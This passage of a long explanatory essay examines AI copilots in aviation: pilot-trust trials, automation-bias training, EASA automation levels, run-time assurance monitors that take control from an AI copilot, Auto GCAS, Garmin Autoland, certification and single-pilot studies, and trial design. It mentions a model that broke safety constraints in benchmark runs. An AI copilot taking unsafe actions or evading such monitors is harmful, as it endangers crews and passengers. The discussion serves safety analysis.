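A hundred correct messages about weather at Munich are good evidence that the next weather message will be correct, but little evidence of how well the software will rate airports for an aircraft with damage its developers never considered. Routine success could even make a crew too confident. One pilot in Ternus's study said that after three good experiences "you think the system is very good". Yet a system that is right only 80 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of being right three times in a row.

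### Eighteen pilots, with and without explanations

Ternus tested the extended system with 18 airline pilots in a cockpit simulator. Nine had two extra pages of explanation, which gave the source of each message, the system's confidence, and details about the airports. The other nine had the same messages without those pages. Each pilot flew two scenarios, one with rising crosswinds at Munich and one with snow closing its runways. Ternus had written the messages with help from pilots and an engineer, and no AI was running.

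The explanations made no measurable difference to how much pilots said they trusted the system. The groups with and without explanations both averaged 3.67 out of 5 after the first scenario and 3.78 after the second. They did differ on whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second scenario, pilots with explanations averaged 3.78 on that question, and the others averaged 2.67.

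Ternus reports that difference as statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weak. Her test statistic gives a *p* of about 0.03 on a one-sided test but about 0.06 on a two-sided test, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. She also compared the groups on many questions. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one would come out significant.

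In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) compared two versions of IPAS with different levels of transparency and reached a broader conclusion, that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. The published abstract gives no figures, and the comparison closely resembles the 2024 trial, so it may not be independent evidence.

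The conclusion is plausible, and raising trust would have been the wrong goal anyway. But the pilots in the 2024 trial judged their own trust, and the false-fire pilots also thought they knew when to believe an alert. None of the advice in the scenarios was designed to be wrong, so the trial couldn't show whether explanations helped pilots reject bad advice. A small change would have tested this, such as basing one crosswind warning on an old weather report and showing the report's age on the explanation page. Ternus could then have counted how many pilots in each group diverted unnecessarily.

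The interviews are more useful for design. Pilots valued the data source most, and seven wanted a direct link to the original. They also wanted to know how old the information was. Several of the nine pilots who received explanations forgot that they could open a message for more detail and did so only after a reminder. This suggests that the most important fact should appear in the message itself.

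IPAS was part of LOKI, a four-year DLR project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. LOKI's recommendations, which DLR summarises in *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), cover more than the display. The project found that trust depends on the AI's performance, clear information about what it can and cannot do, training, and the gradual introduction of new functions. Information about the AI's limits can make trust more accurate. Gradual introduction can too, but only if pilots see the system's mistakes along the way, because otherwise they will just get used to it.

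### What an explanation can do in seconds

*Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) sets a demanding standard, that pilots should be able to understand how the AI reached its result while they carry out their tasks on the flight deck. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a ten-second explanation has 25 words, enough for something like "Crosswind at Munich is above the company limit. Source: airport weather report, five minutes old. Check the wind with the tower before deciding."

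The message includes a reason, a source and a way to check. It leaves out how the software weighed the factors, which would take much longer to explain and which the pilot could not verify in flight. A specific check may also work better than Skitka's general "Verify", because the pilot would not have to decide where to look, but researchers would have to test that. The IPAS trial does not show how well such short explanations work, since its crosswind warning appeared 225 nautical miles from Munich, half an hour away at 450 knots.

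A coherent reason can also make wrong advice more convincing, so an explanation protects the crew only when it gives them something to check against evidence from outside the AI copilot. At Telluride, a quotation from the G36 handbook would have exposed the flap mistake, and a pilot still on the ground had plenty of time to read it.

Confidence displays give the pilot an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right this time. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that pilots who know only a system's overall reliability will struggle to decide case by case whether to follow it. They tested a display that continually updated the confidence of a decision aid for pilots, and found that it improved the match between the pilots' trust and the aid's performance.

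Suppose a copilot gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90. In 80 of the 100 cases it is right 99 percent of the time, and in the other 20 only 54 percent. A pilot who knows only the average and follows all the advice will accept ten wrong answers. If the display identifies the 20 doubtful cases and the pilot catches every error in them, about one wrong answer gets through.

This works only if the confidence figures are realistic. The estimates of SafeTeam's approach monitor were overconfident, and pilots who saw them would have been worse informed than pilots who saw none. The figures are likely to be least realistic in an unanticipated situation, because developers have had no similar cases to check them against. The pilots in the IPAS trial were unsure what they would gain from a confidence level, and several said they could interpret one only after experience with the system. That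 seems right, since a reading of 80 percent means little to a pilot who has never seen how often such advice is wrong.

### Training with deliberately wrong advice

Simulator sessions could supply that experience. An instructor would have the AI copilot give mostly good advice, with a few errors that the crew could catch by checking the instruments or the handbook. The instructor would then review each decision with the crew. No trial appears to have tested this training with airline crews and a language model, but two older experiments suggest what to expect.

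In Skitka's second experiment, one group of students learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 percent), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. No other measure worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings are compatible because Skitka's training achieved a worthwhile reduction of about a third but left many of the errors.

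People who experience one kind of automation failure in training may learn to guard only against that kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial plant with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors but followed wrong diagnoses just as often as the second. Crews would therefore need practice with wrong diagnoses, outdated data and checklists for the wrong conditions, as well as with missing warnings.

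The training could also make crews reject too much right advice. Suppose an airline's AI copilot gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 950 are right. Before training, crews accept 64 percent of the wrong advice and reject 5 percent of the right advice. Afterwards they accept only 43 percent of the wrong advice, as Skitka's students did, but reject 15 percent of the right advice.

| | Before training | After training |
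|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 32 | 21 or 22 |
| Right advice rejected | 47 or 48 | 142 or 143 |

The training prevents about 10 acceptances of wrong advice but causes 95 rejections of right advice, so it is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Skitka's experiment counted only omission and commission errors, so it can't show whether the trained students also became too suspicious.

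For the same reason, instructors would have to tell crews that the session contains far more errors than they will see in service. They would also have to repeat the training when the developer changes the underlying model. A new version may be more accurate overall but still make mistakes where the old one was reliable, and the crew will have learned from the old one.

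## What the copilot may do and what takes over when it fails

Even well-trained crews will accept some wrong advice, so the harm a copilot can do also depends on how much it can change before a pilot notices a mistake. Developers can limit the harm by restricting what the software can do or by adding a backup that takes over when it fails.

### From showing information to acting alone

EASA's March 2024 concept paper for companies seeking approval for machine learning defines six levels by how much authority passes from the human to the software. The demands on attention in the last column follow from these definitions, but EASA does not state them.

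| Level | What the software does | Pilot's authority | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Notice it and interpret it |
| 1B | Supports a decision, for example by offering options | Full | Compare the options with other evidence |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the pilot's direction | Full | Check each decision, then watch the result |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Keep watching and be ready to intervene |
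| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a human who can override it | Limited | Return to the problem when an alert comes |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | Nothing |

The Stanford document search is close to Level 1A, and software that ranks diversion airports is at 1B. The Merlin test flight, in which the pilot had to authorise the turn, fits 2A. A system's level is the highest it reaches in any task, so a copilot that spends nearly all its time finding manual pages but can also turn the aircraft without asking would count as 2B for the whole flight.

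More automation does not steadily reduce the demand on attention. At Level 1, the pilot does the work and sees the evidence along the way. At Level 2B, the pilot has less to do but must watch closely enough to catch an error that may not come for months, which people are poor at doing. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

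The levels also don't measure danger. Advice to shut down the wrong engine is only Level 1B, but a pilot who follows it may lose the aircraft. Asking for consent prevents only the mistakes that pilots refuse to approve. The students in Skitka's first experiment followed 65 percent of the computer's wrong instructions. If pilots approved wrong actions at the same rate, a consent button would stop 35 percent of them.

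### Asking first or acting first in DARWIN

The European project DARWIN has tested software that asks for consent and software that does not. Its partner DLR built a "teaming display" that lists pending cockpit tasks and shows whether the pilot or the software should do each one. The display can assign tasks based on the pilot's current performance, and the pilot can change the assignments by hand.

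DLR (2025) tried two versions with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator from 16 June to 11 July 2025. In one version, the pilot had to agree before a task changed hands, and the display offered several solutions when there was a decision to make. In the other, tasks changed hands automatically, and the display offered one solution that the pilot could accept or reject. Each pilot flew four situations, with and without the display.

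Four days after the last session, DLR announced that the display can support a pilot who is flying alone. It gave no figures and did not say which version worked better. The two versions also differed in both consent and the number of options, so a difference in results would not show which of these caused it.

If the software asks before taking over a task from a struggling pilot, it has to ask when the pilot has the least attention to spare. If it takes the task without asking, the pilot may not realise that the software is now handling the radio, for example. A crew could avoid some of these problems by agreeing before the flight which tasks the software may take and when, much as two pilots brief their roles before departure.

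DARWIN's flight trials took place separately in May 2025 near Gorizia in north-eastern Italy. Four test pilots made four flights in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft, and acted out several emergencies. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system gave increasingly strong alerts and took over tasks. Simulated incapacitation triggered an emergency automatic landing procedure. In simulated passenger medical emergencies, the system took over tasks such as suggesting a diversion and contacting the controller.

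DLR reports no measurements from these flights. The flights show that the partners could install the system and run through the scenarios in the air, which is worthwhile at this stage. They can't show how well the system detects drowsiness, because a test pilot who is acting drowsy is awake and may close their eyes more obviously than a tired pilot would.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use software that nobody can fully verify, by surrounding it with simpler software that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early form in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards body ASTM International has published a standard, F3269, for using run-time assurance on aircraft.

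Suppose an AI copilot is flying a descent towards an airport among hills. The copilot is the complex function, and it may weigh the weather, the traffic and the controller's instructions in ways that its developers can't fully explain. A separate monitor reads only a few quantities, such as height above the terrain and rate of descent.

The monitor applies a switching rule, which has to act while the backup can still save the aircraft. Let *h* be the height above the highest ground ahead, *w* the rate of descent, *τ* the delay before the backup takes effect, *a* the upward acceleration it can then produce, and *m* a safety margin. The copilot may keep control as long as

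*h* > *wτ* + *w*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

At a descent rate of 50 feet per second (3,000 feet per minute), with a delay of 2 seconds, an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared (about a quarter of gravity) and a margin of 200 feet, the monitor has to switch at 456 feet. If the aircraft descends twice as fast, the switching height rises to 1,025 feet.

The backup then takes control. In this example it levels the wings, adds thrust and climbs. It does not navigate to the airport, which keeps it simple enough to test thoroughly. The rule for returning control to the copilot needs a larger margin than the rule for taking it away, or control could switch between the copilot and the backup every few seconds.

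A monitor and backup can make crashes much rarer. If the copilot steers toward the ground once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to prevent a crash in one of every 100,000 such cases, the aircraft hits the ground once in 100 million hours. But this calculation assumes the failures are independent. If the copilot descends because an altimeter reads too high, and the monitor relies on the same altimeter, the same fault causes both to fail.

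The switching rule also depends on the aircraft being able to accelerate at a quarter of gravity. Damage can reduce the available acceleration well below that, and the monitor will then switch too late. On United 232, the controls that such a backup would have used no longer worked. Run-time assurance therefore protects against unexpected behaviour by the copilot much better than against unexpected changes in the aircraft's condition.

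### Why advice is harder to contain

A monitor can calculate the limits of a flight path, but whether advice is good often depends on what the crew is still trying to find out. In the Cessna's electrical fire procedure, opening the cabin vents is correct once the fire is out and dangerous before then. To decide whether to block that advice, a monitor would have to determine whether the fire was out. If it could do that reliably, the crew would want its diagnosis instead of the copilot's.

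Ordinary software can check some parts of the copilot's answer against fixed limits. It can reject a speed below stall speed, an airport whose runway is too short, or a checklist for another aircraft type. It can also hold back any instruction to shut down an engine until the crew has compared the engine instruments. These checks catch errors that someone could describe in advance, but a fluent misdiagnosis can pass all of them. A novelty detector could monitor for a wider range of problems, although most of its warnings would be false.

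The backup is also a problem when no checklist fits the situation. If a monitor rejects the copilot's advice during a known emergency, the crew can go back to the printed checklist. In an unanticipated situation, the copilot can stop giving advice, which at least does no further harm, but the pilots then have only their own judgement.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance and the pilots who trust it

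The US Air Force has had a narrow system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows rules written by engineers and uses no machine learning. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began at once, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It takes over from the human pilot, who is the complex function in run-time assurance terms.

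In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

The engineers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

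A system that acts automatically can intervene later than one that warns the pilot. If a fighter is descending at 500 feet per second, a computer that responds in half a second can let it descend 1,250 feet further before acting than a warning system that allows the pilot three seconds to react. Pilots fly many deliberate manoeuvres within that margin, and a warning system would treat them as emergencies.

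In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues examined why test pilots came to accept the collision avoidance system. The pilots' trust depended on the near absence of nuisance activations, on a recovery that resembled what a pilot would have done, and on training in which they could see the system work. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons and colleagues found that novices and experienced pilots trusted the system about equally, but novices reported more potential for complacency. The study measured this potential with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that novices flew less carefully.

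Trust in Auto GCAS is unusually easy to justify because the system has one job, pilots can see whether it did that job, and testers can check it by repeatedly flying at a mountain. An AI copilot that diagnoses rare failures has none of these advantages, so Auto GCAS's record is a poor reason to trust one.

### Garmin Autoland over Colorado

Garmin Autoland, the system behind the PC-12 PRO's Safety Autoland, has broader powers because it flies and lands the aircraft, again by rules its engineers wrote. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can start on its own. The pilots can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

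The first reported use of Garmin's Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop. The 1984 aircraft had been fitted with Autoland that February, according to King Air magazine. It had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure. Daleo reports in *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that the head of the operating company said the system activated on its own after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. Autoland landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

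Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. But the operator told reporters that both pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged.

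So the system took control from two pilots who could still fly the aircraft. That design was defensible because people at high altitude without oxygen can lose their judgement before they notice anything wrong, and a system that waited for proof might act too late. The pilots could also override it. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real landing, though one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. Because neither pilot was incapacitated, the flight doesn't show whether the system can detect incapacitation.

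Detection is difficult mainly because incapacitation is so rare. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) put the rate for pilots aged 55 to 65 on the order of one in a million. If that means once in a million flight hours, a detector that wrongly takes over once in 10,000 hours would take control from 100 healthy pilots for each incapacitated one. Those false activations are tolerable only if pilots can cancel them easily, but then a confused pilot could also cancel a correct one.

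### How rare a failure has to be

For large aeroplanes, the FAA and EASA set the acceptable probability of a system failure according to its consequences. They also set the software's assurance level, which ranges from D for a minor effect to A for a catastrophic one and determines how rigorously the developer has to work.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
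|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work, or a clearly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, or a few people die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes has been less strict, with a limit of one in a million for catastrophic failures in the smallest single-engine piston types.

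The probabilities describe equipment that breaks. Engineers do not normally calculate a probability for a mistake in software, because the same inputs produce the same mistake every time, so they rely on the assurance level. Neither method fits machine learning well, because a trained model doesn't wear out, but its errors appear across a range of situations and developers usually measure them as rates.

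Those rates can look reassuring when the copilot is rarely needed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the AeroCopilotBench tests, broke a safety constraint in 6 of 219 runs, or 2.7 percent. If an emergency of that kind happened once in 10,000 flight hours, the model would take an unsafe action about once in 365,000 hours. That rate is within the limit for a major failure but about 27 times the limit for a hazardous one. The crew in the emergency would still face a 1 in 37 risk of an unsafe action. Rates from a simulated cockpit can't simply be applied to real flights, and the amount of testing the stricter targets would require is a separate problem.

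A developer can also argue that wrong advice is a minor failure because the pilot will check it, but regulators do not accept that argument for the basic instruments. They require a false attitude reading on both pilots' main displays to be extremely improbable, the standard for catastrophic failures, because the crew may follow it into the ground. An AI copilot's diagnosis may deserve similar treatment if crews act on it without checking, as nearly all the pilots who received the false engine fire message did.

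EASA says in its concept paper that it will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components below assurance levels A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. The paper also rules out lowering the assurance level of any item inside a machine-learning component. This seems to limit how much credit a developer can claim for a backup within the component, though a separate monitor outside it may still help.

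### Where the approval rules stand

EASA describes its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2. The rulemaking group included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, so the American regulator had some influence on the European text. EASA planned to publish the second proposal, on particular parts of aviation, in 2026.

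In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). Guidance on large language models, which most recent cockpit assistants depend on, is less settled. The 2024 issue left them for later, and in September 2026 EASA still listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference.

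All this guidance requires developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data and tests cover them. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers "edge-case conditions", but an unanticipated situation may fall outside the defined conditions, where the approval evidence does not apply.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building up from experience. It also warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA, by contrast, writes of "human-AI teaming". The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set requirements for applicants. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to regular leadership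 reviews of certification and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

The FAA's handling of Embraer's automatic take-off system shows how regulators treat automation with a clear boundary. Embraer wants its E195-E2 airliner to raise its own nose at take-off and control the initial climb. Existing rules assume that a human performs this manoeuvre, so the FAA has proposed special conditions. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* reports that, with both engines working, the system may not lengthen the take-off by more than 1 percent. After an engine failure, the aircraft has to stay within the distance published in its flight manual. Embraer can measure both on a runway, but no comparable measurement exists for a copilot's advice about a failure that nobody has described. Even for this simpler system,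 the FAA proposed the conditions only in October 2026, almost five years after Embraer applied in December 2021, and they are not yet an approval.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies in cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting, and the new arrangement could make some of those extra pilots unnecessary. The more ambitious step is single-pilot operation for the whole flight.

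The manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already fly themselves for most of the cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. One pilot already flies alone at times, during a colleague's toilet break or a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes. Longer rests might leave both pilots fresher for the landing, but the EASA study could not establish this. Merlin points to a shortage of crews, and CNN cites Boeing's estimate that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over two decades. A shortage explains why airlines want the change, but it isn't evidence that the change is safe.

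Rutten and colleagues used interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments to compare the proposal with today's two-pilot flights. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

One reason is cross-checking. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can question any decision, so a lone pilot would have to check his or her own work. A colleague also notices illogical inputs, sweating or a change of skin colour, and can ask what is wrong. In one simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect an incapacitation, and the equipment the researchers reviewed was not accurate enough to match this.

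If a lone pilot collapses about once in a million hours, and regulators applied their limit for catastrophic failures of one per billion hours, the detector and backup together could fail in only one in 1,000 collapses. This is a rough guide to how reliable they would have to be, because the limit is meant for equipment and not for people.

A sleeping colleague is slow to help. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. When an engine failed in cruise on United 232, the crew had 44 minutes before they reached the runway. The study's own simulator trials found no effect of grogginess on the crews' performance, but few pilots took part. In another experiment, most pilots had trouble keeping to the waiting period after waking, and several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to an emergency.

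Toilet breaks are also a difficulty. In the study's experiments, the pilot at the controls could not leave the seat during the 150-minute rest periods, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

The manufacturers did not give details of several planned systems to the researchers, who therefore could not assess them. "Cannot be demonstrated" thus does not mean that the researchers had shown the concept to be unsafe. The report's conclusions are not EASA's official position, but the agency has acted in line with them. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030.

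### What the pilots' associations want

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) called the study a validation of its safety concerns but "not a final verdict". It also warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience", as Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports. For now, the commercial case is weaker than that phrase implies. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign of such a change. The associations have jobs to protect, but the problems with cross-checking and incapacitation exist regardless.

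*AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) summarises the wider position of IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association on AI. They accept AI as a support tool and want it to present options instead of directives. They want pilots to be able to override it at all times, and its reasoning to be open to inspection. They also hold that if pilots answer for the outcome of a flight, they should have matching authority over the systems they use.

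The demand for an override is consistent with Auto GCAS and Autoland. The objection to directives is harder to apply everywhere. Airliners already carry collision-avoidance equipment that issues commands to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and pilots follow them because there is no time to compare options. A better rule might allow directives for a few urgent dangers that designers can define and test, and require options for everything else. The associations also want monitoring of pilots' eyes and bodies to be voluntary. That is reasonable for privacy, but if a lone pilot declined it, this monitoring could not detect that the pilot was incapacitated.

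Their most serious long-term objection is that relying on AI will dull pilots' skills, and some older evidence supports it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly held up, even when they practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept those mental skills better.

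A conventional autopilot takes over hand-flying, a skill that proved fairly durable. An AI copilot would take over diagnosis and planning, which are closer to the skills that faded. A study of sixteen pilots using an older kind of automation is too limited to establish how fast these skills would fade with an AI copilot, and a copilot that asked pilots for their own diagnosis first might slow the loss or even give them practice. But a crew that has let the copilot diagnose every ordinary fault for ten years will have had little practice when a fault occurs that the copilot can't explain.

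## Testing an AI copilot with pilots

Limits and backups reduce the harm from bad advice, but a regulator also needs to know whether crews do better with the copilot than without it. Software tests can't show this, because the outcome depends on what pilots notice, ask and believe while they are busy flying. Testers have to put pilots in a cockpit, give them a failure to handle and measure what happens.

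### The Stanford and Air Force trial

The Stanford laboratory that built LeRAAT has run such a trial of its iPad assistant with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The flights were part of a capstone project in which the school's students design a flight test and its safety plan (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*).

The researchers used a full-motion simulator at Stanford for failures too dangerous to attempt in the air, including cascading failures, in which one fault leads to another. Separately, 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, "once without the AI assistant and once with it". The team wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well the pilots could diagnose failures that are hard to interpret. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, said he also learned what information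 pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure.

In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. As of early October 2026, they do not appear to have published any results, so there is no public evidence of whether the assistant helped, did harm or made no difference. The team has also built a newer version that talks to pilots and can process images, so any results from this study will describe an older assistant.

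Beach leaves out details that will affect how much the tests can show. Each pilot may have flown one scenario alone and the other with the assistant, or both scenarios both ways. If they flew both scenarios both ways, they would already have known each fault the second time. Beach also doesn't say which flight came first, or what the pilots used to find information without the assistant.

How the unassisted pilots looked up information matters, because the obvious alternative to the assistant is a plain search box for the same manuals on the same iPad. If those pilots had to leaf through paper, any gain might come from searchable documents rather than the language model. In the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, most pilots said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which the version without AI also offered.

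The choice of pilots also limits the results. FlightGlobal describes them as test pilot students, who are experienced military aviators learning to evaluate unfamiliar equipment. They may be better at spotting a bad answer than the private pilots whom Schlichting and colleagues expected to benefit most. Students who train together may also tell one another which failures to expect.

### How practice can look like a benefit

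Pilots differ widely in experience and speed, so it is efficient to compare each pilot's performance with and without the assistant. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of diagnosis times across pilots, *ρ* the correlation between one pilot's two times, and *n* the number of pilots. The standard error of the average difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[ 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *n* ].

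With a standard deviation of 40 seconds, a correlation of 0.6 and 24 pilots, the standard error is about 7 seconds. If the researchers instead split the 24 pilots into two groups of 12, the standard error would be about 16 seconds. They would need 120 pilots across the two groups to reduce it to about 7 seconds.

The drawback is that pilots have had some practice by the second flight. Suppose the assistant has no effect. Pilots take 120 seconds to diagnose the fault in scenario A if they fly it first. Scenario B is easier and takes 15 seconds less, and practice saves 20 seconds on whichever flight comes second. If every pilot flies A without the assistant and then B with it, the average time falls from 120 to 85 seconds, so the assistant appears to save 35 seconds.

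A balanced trial avoids this by dividing the pilots at random into four groups of six:

| First flight | Second flight | Time without assistant | Time with assistant | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without | B with | 120 s | 85 s | 35 s |
| A with | B without | 85 s | 120 s | −35 s |
| B without | A with | 105 s | 100 s | 5 s |
| B with | A without | 100 s | 105 s | −5 s |

The average saving is zero, which is correct. If the assistant really saved 10 seconds, every figure in the last column would rise by 10, and so would the average.

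Balancing works less well if what pilots learn depends on which version they use first. If the assistant directs a pilot to an electrical fault on the first flight, the pilot may learn to check the electrical system on the second. The assistant's help would then shorten the unassisted time too, and the trial would understate its benefit. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first flights, 12 with the assistant and 12 without, but the standard error then returns to 16 seconds.

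The scenarios should also be similarly difficult. A scenario so easy that every pilot solves it immediately can't reveal any difference between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues had four additional pilots review their scenarios in a focus group before the main study, then refined them using the comments. Researchers could also measure the difference in difficulty by having a few pilots fly both scenarios unassisted beforehand.

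All the pilots need practice with the assistant before the first measured flight, or the trial will partly measure how fast they learn to use an iPad app. The researchers also have to include every pilot they recruit in the results. In the Telluride experiment, pilots could refuse to fly, which was a safe decision, but Arnold and colleagues reported only those who flew. If an assistant makes pilots more cautious, leaving out the refusals hides part of its benefit.

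### What to measure

Researchers should measure diagnosis time from when the first sign of the failure appears in the cockpit to when the pilot names a fault. Starting when the pilot opens the assistant would leave out the time the pilot took to notice that something was wrong. The researchers should agree beforehand on what counts as a correct answer, and whoever marks the answers should not know which pilots had the assistant.

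A test should report time and correctness together, because pilots can get faster while making more mistakes. For example, 24 pilots might average 100 seconds without the assistant, with 20 of them right, and 60 seconds with it, with only 14 right. The average time would fall by 40 percent, but six more pilots would be treating the wrong fault.

A trial with 24 pilots can detect only fairly large changes in correctness. In a hypothetical trial where each pilot flies once with the assistant and once without it, 14 pilots diagnose the failure correctly on both flights, three on neither, six only with the assistant and one only without it. The success rate is 63 percent without the assistant and 83 percent with it, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The comparison depends on the seven pilots whose results differed between flights. If the assistant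 made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to do better with it or without it, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5 percent of the time. With nine such pilots, a split of eight to one would pass the threshold.

Deviation from the flight path is important because a pilot who is reading an iPad is not looking at the flight instruments. Beach does not list it among the trial's goals. A common measure is the root mean square error. If *e* is the difference between the assigned altitude and the actual one, sampled *n* times, it is

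√[ (*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *eₙ*²) / *n* ].

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but averaging over a long flight can still make a short lapse look small. An aircraft that is 50 feet off for 290 seconds and then 600 feet off for 10 seconds has a root mean square error of about 120 feet. Controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the researchers should also report the largest error.

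Researchers can measure workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which gives one score after the flight. They can also time the pilot's response to a small extra task, such as answering a radio call. A slow reply suggests that the pilot had little attention left at that moment.

Situation awareness is easier to test in a simulator than in flight. The psychologist Mica Endsley introduced a method in the 1980s in which researchers freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the displays, and ask the pilot questions such as what the altitude is, how much fuel remains and what will happen next. Researchers can't pause a real flight, so they have to ask questions while the pilot is flying, which adds to the workload, or rely on a less direct measure such as eye tracking.

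Pilots' opinions are the easiest measure to collect, and for some assistants they are nearly the only evidence. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes MATE, an assistant that answers questions from tactical manuals without an internet connection. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated the answers MATE gave to five questions when running on each of three language models. The models' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. If every pilot rated every answer once, each average comes from 15 ratings, and the total scores of the best and worst models differ by only six points.

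The pilots' main criticism was that MATE did not always retrieve relevant text. Their high ratings don't show that pilots would make better decisions with its answers, or that they would notice when an answer was wrong.

### The statistics of rare failures

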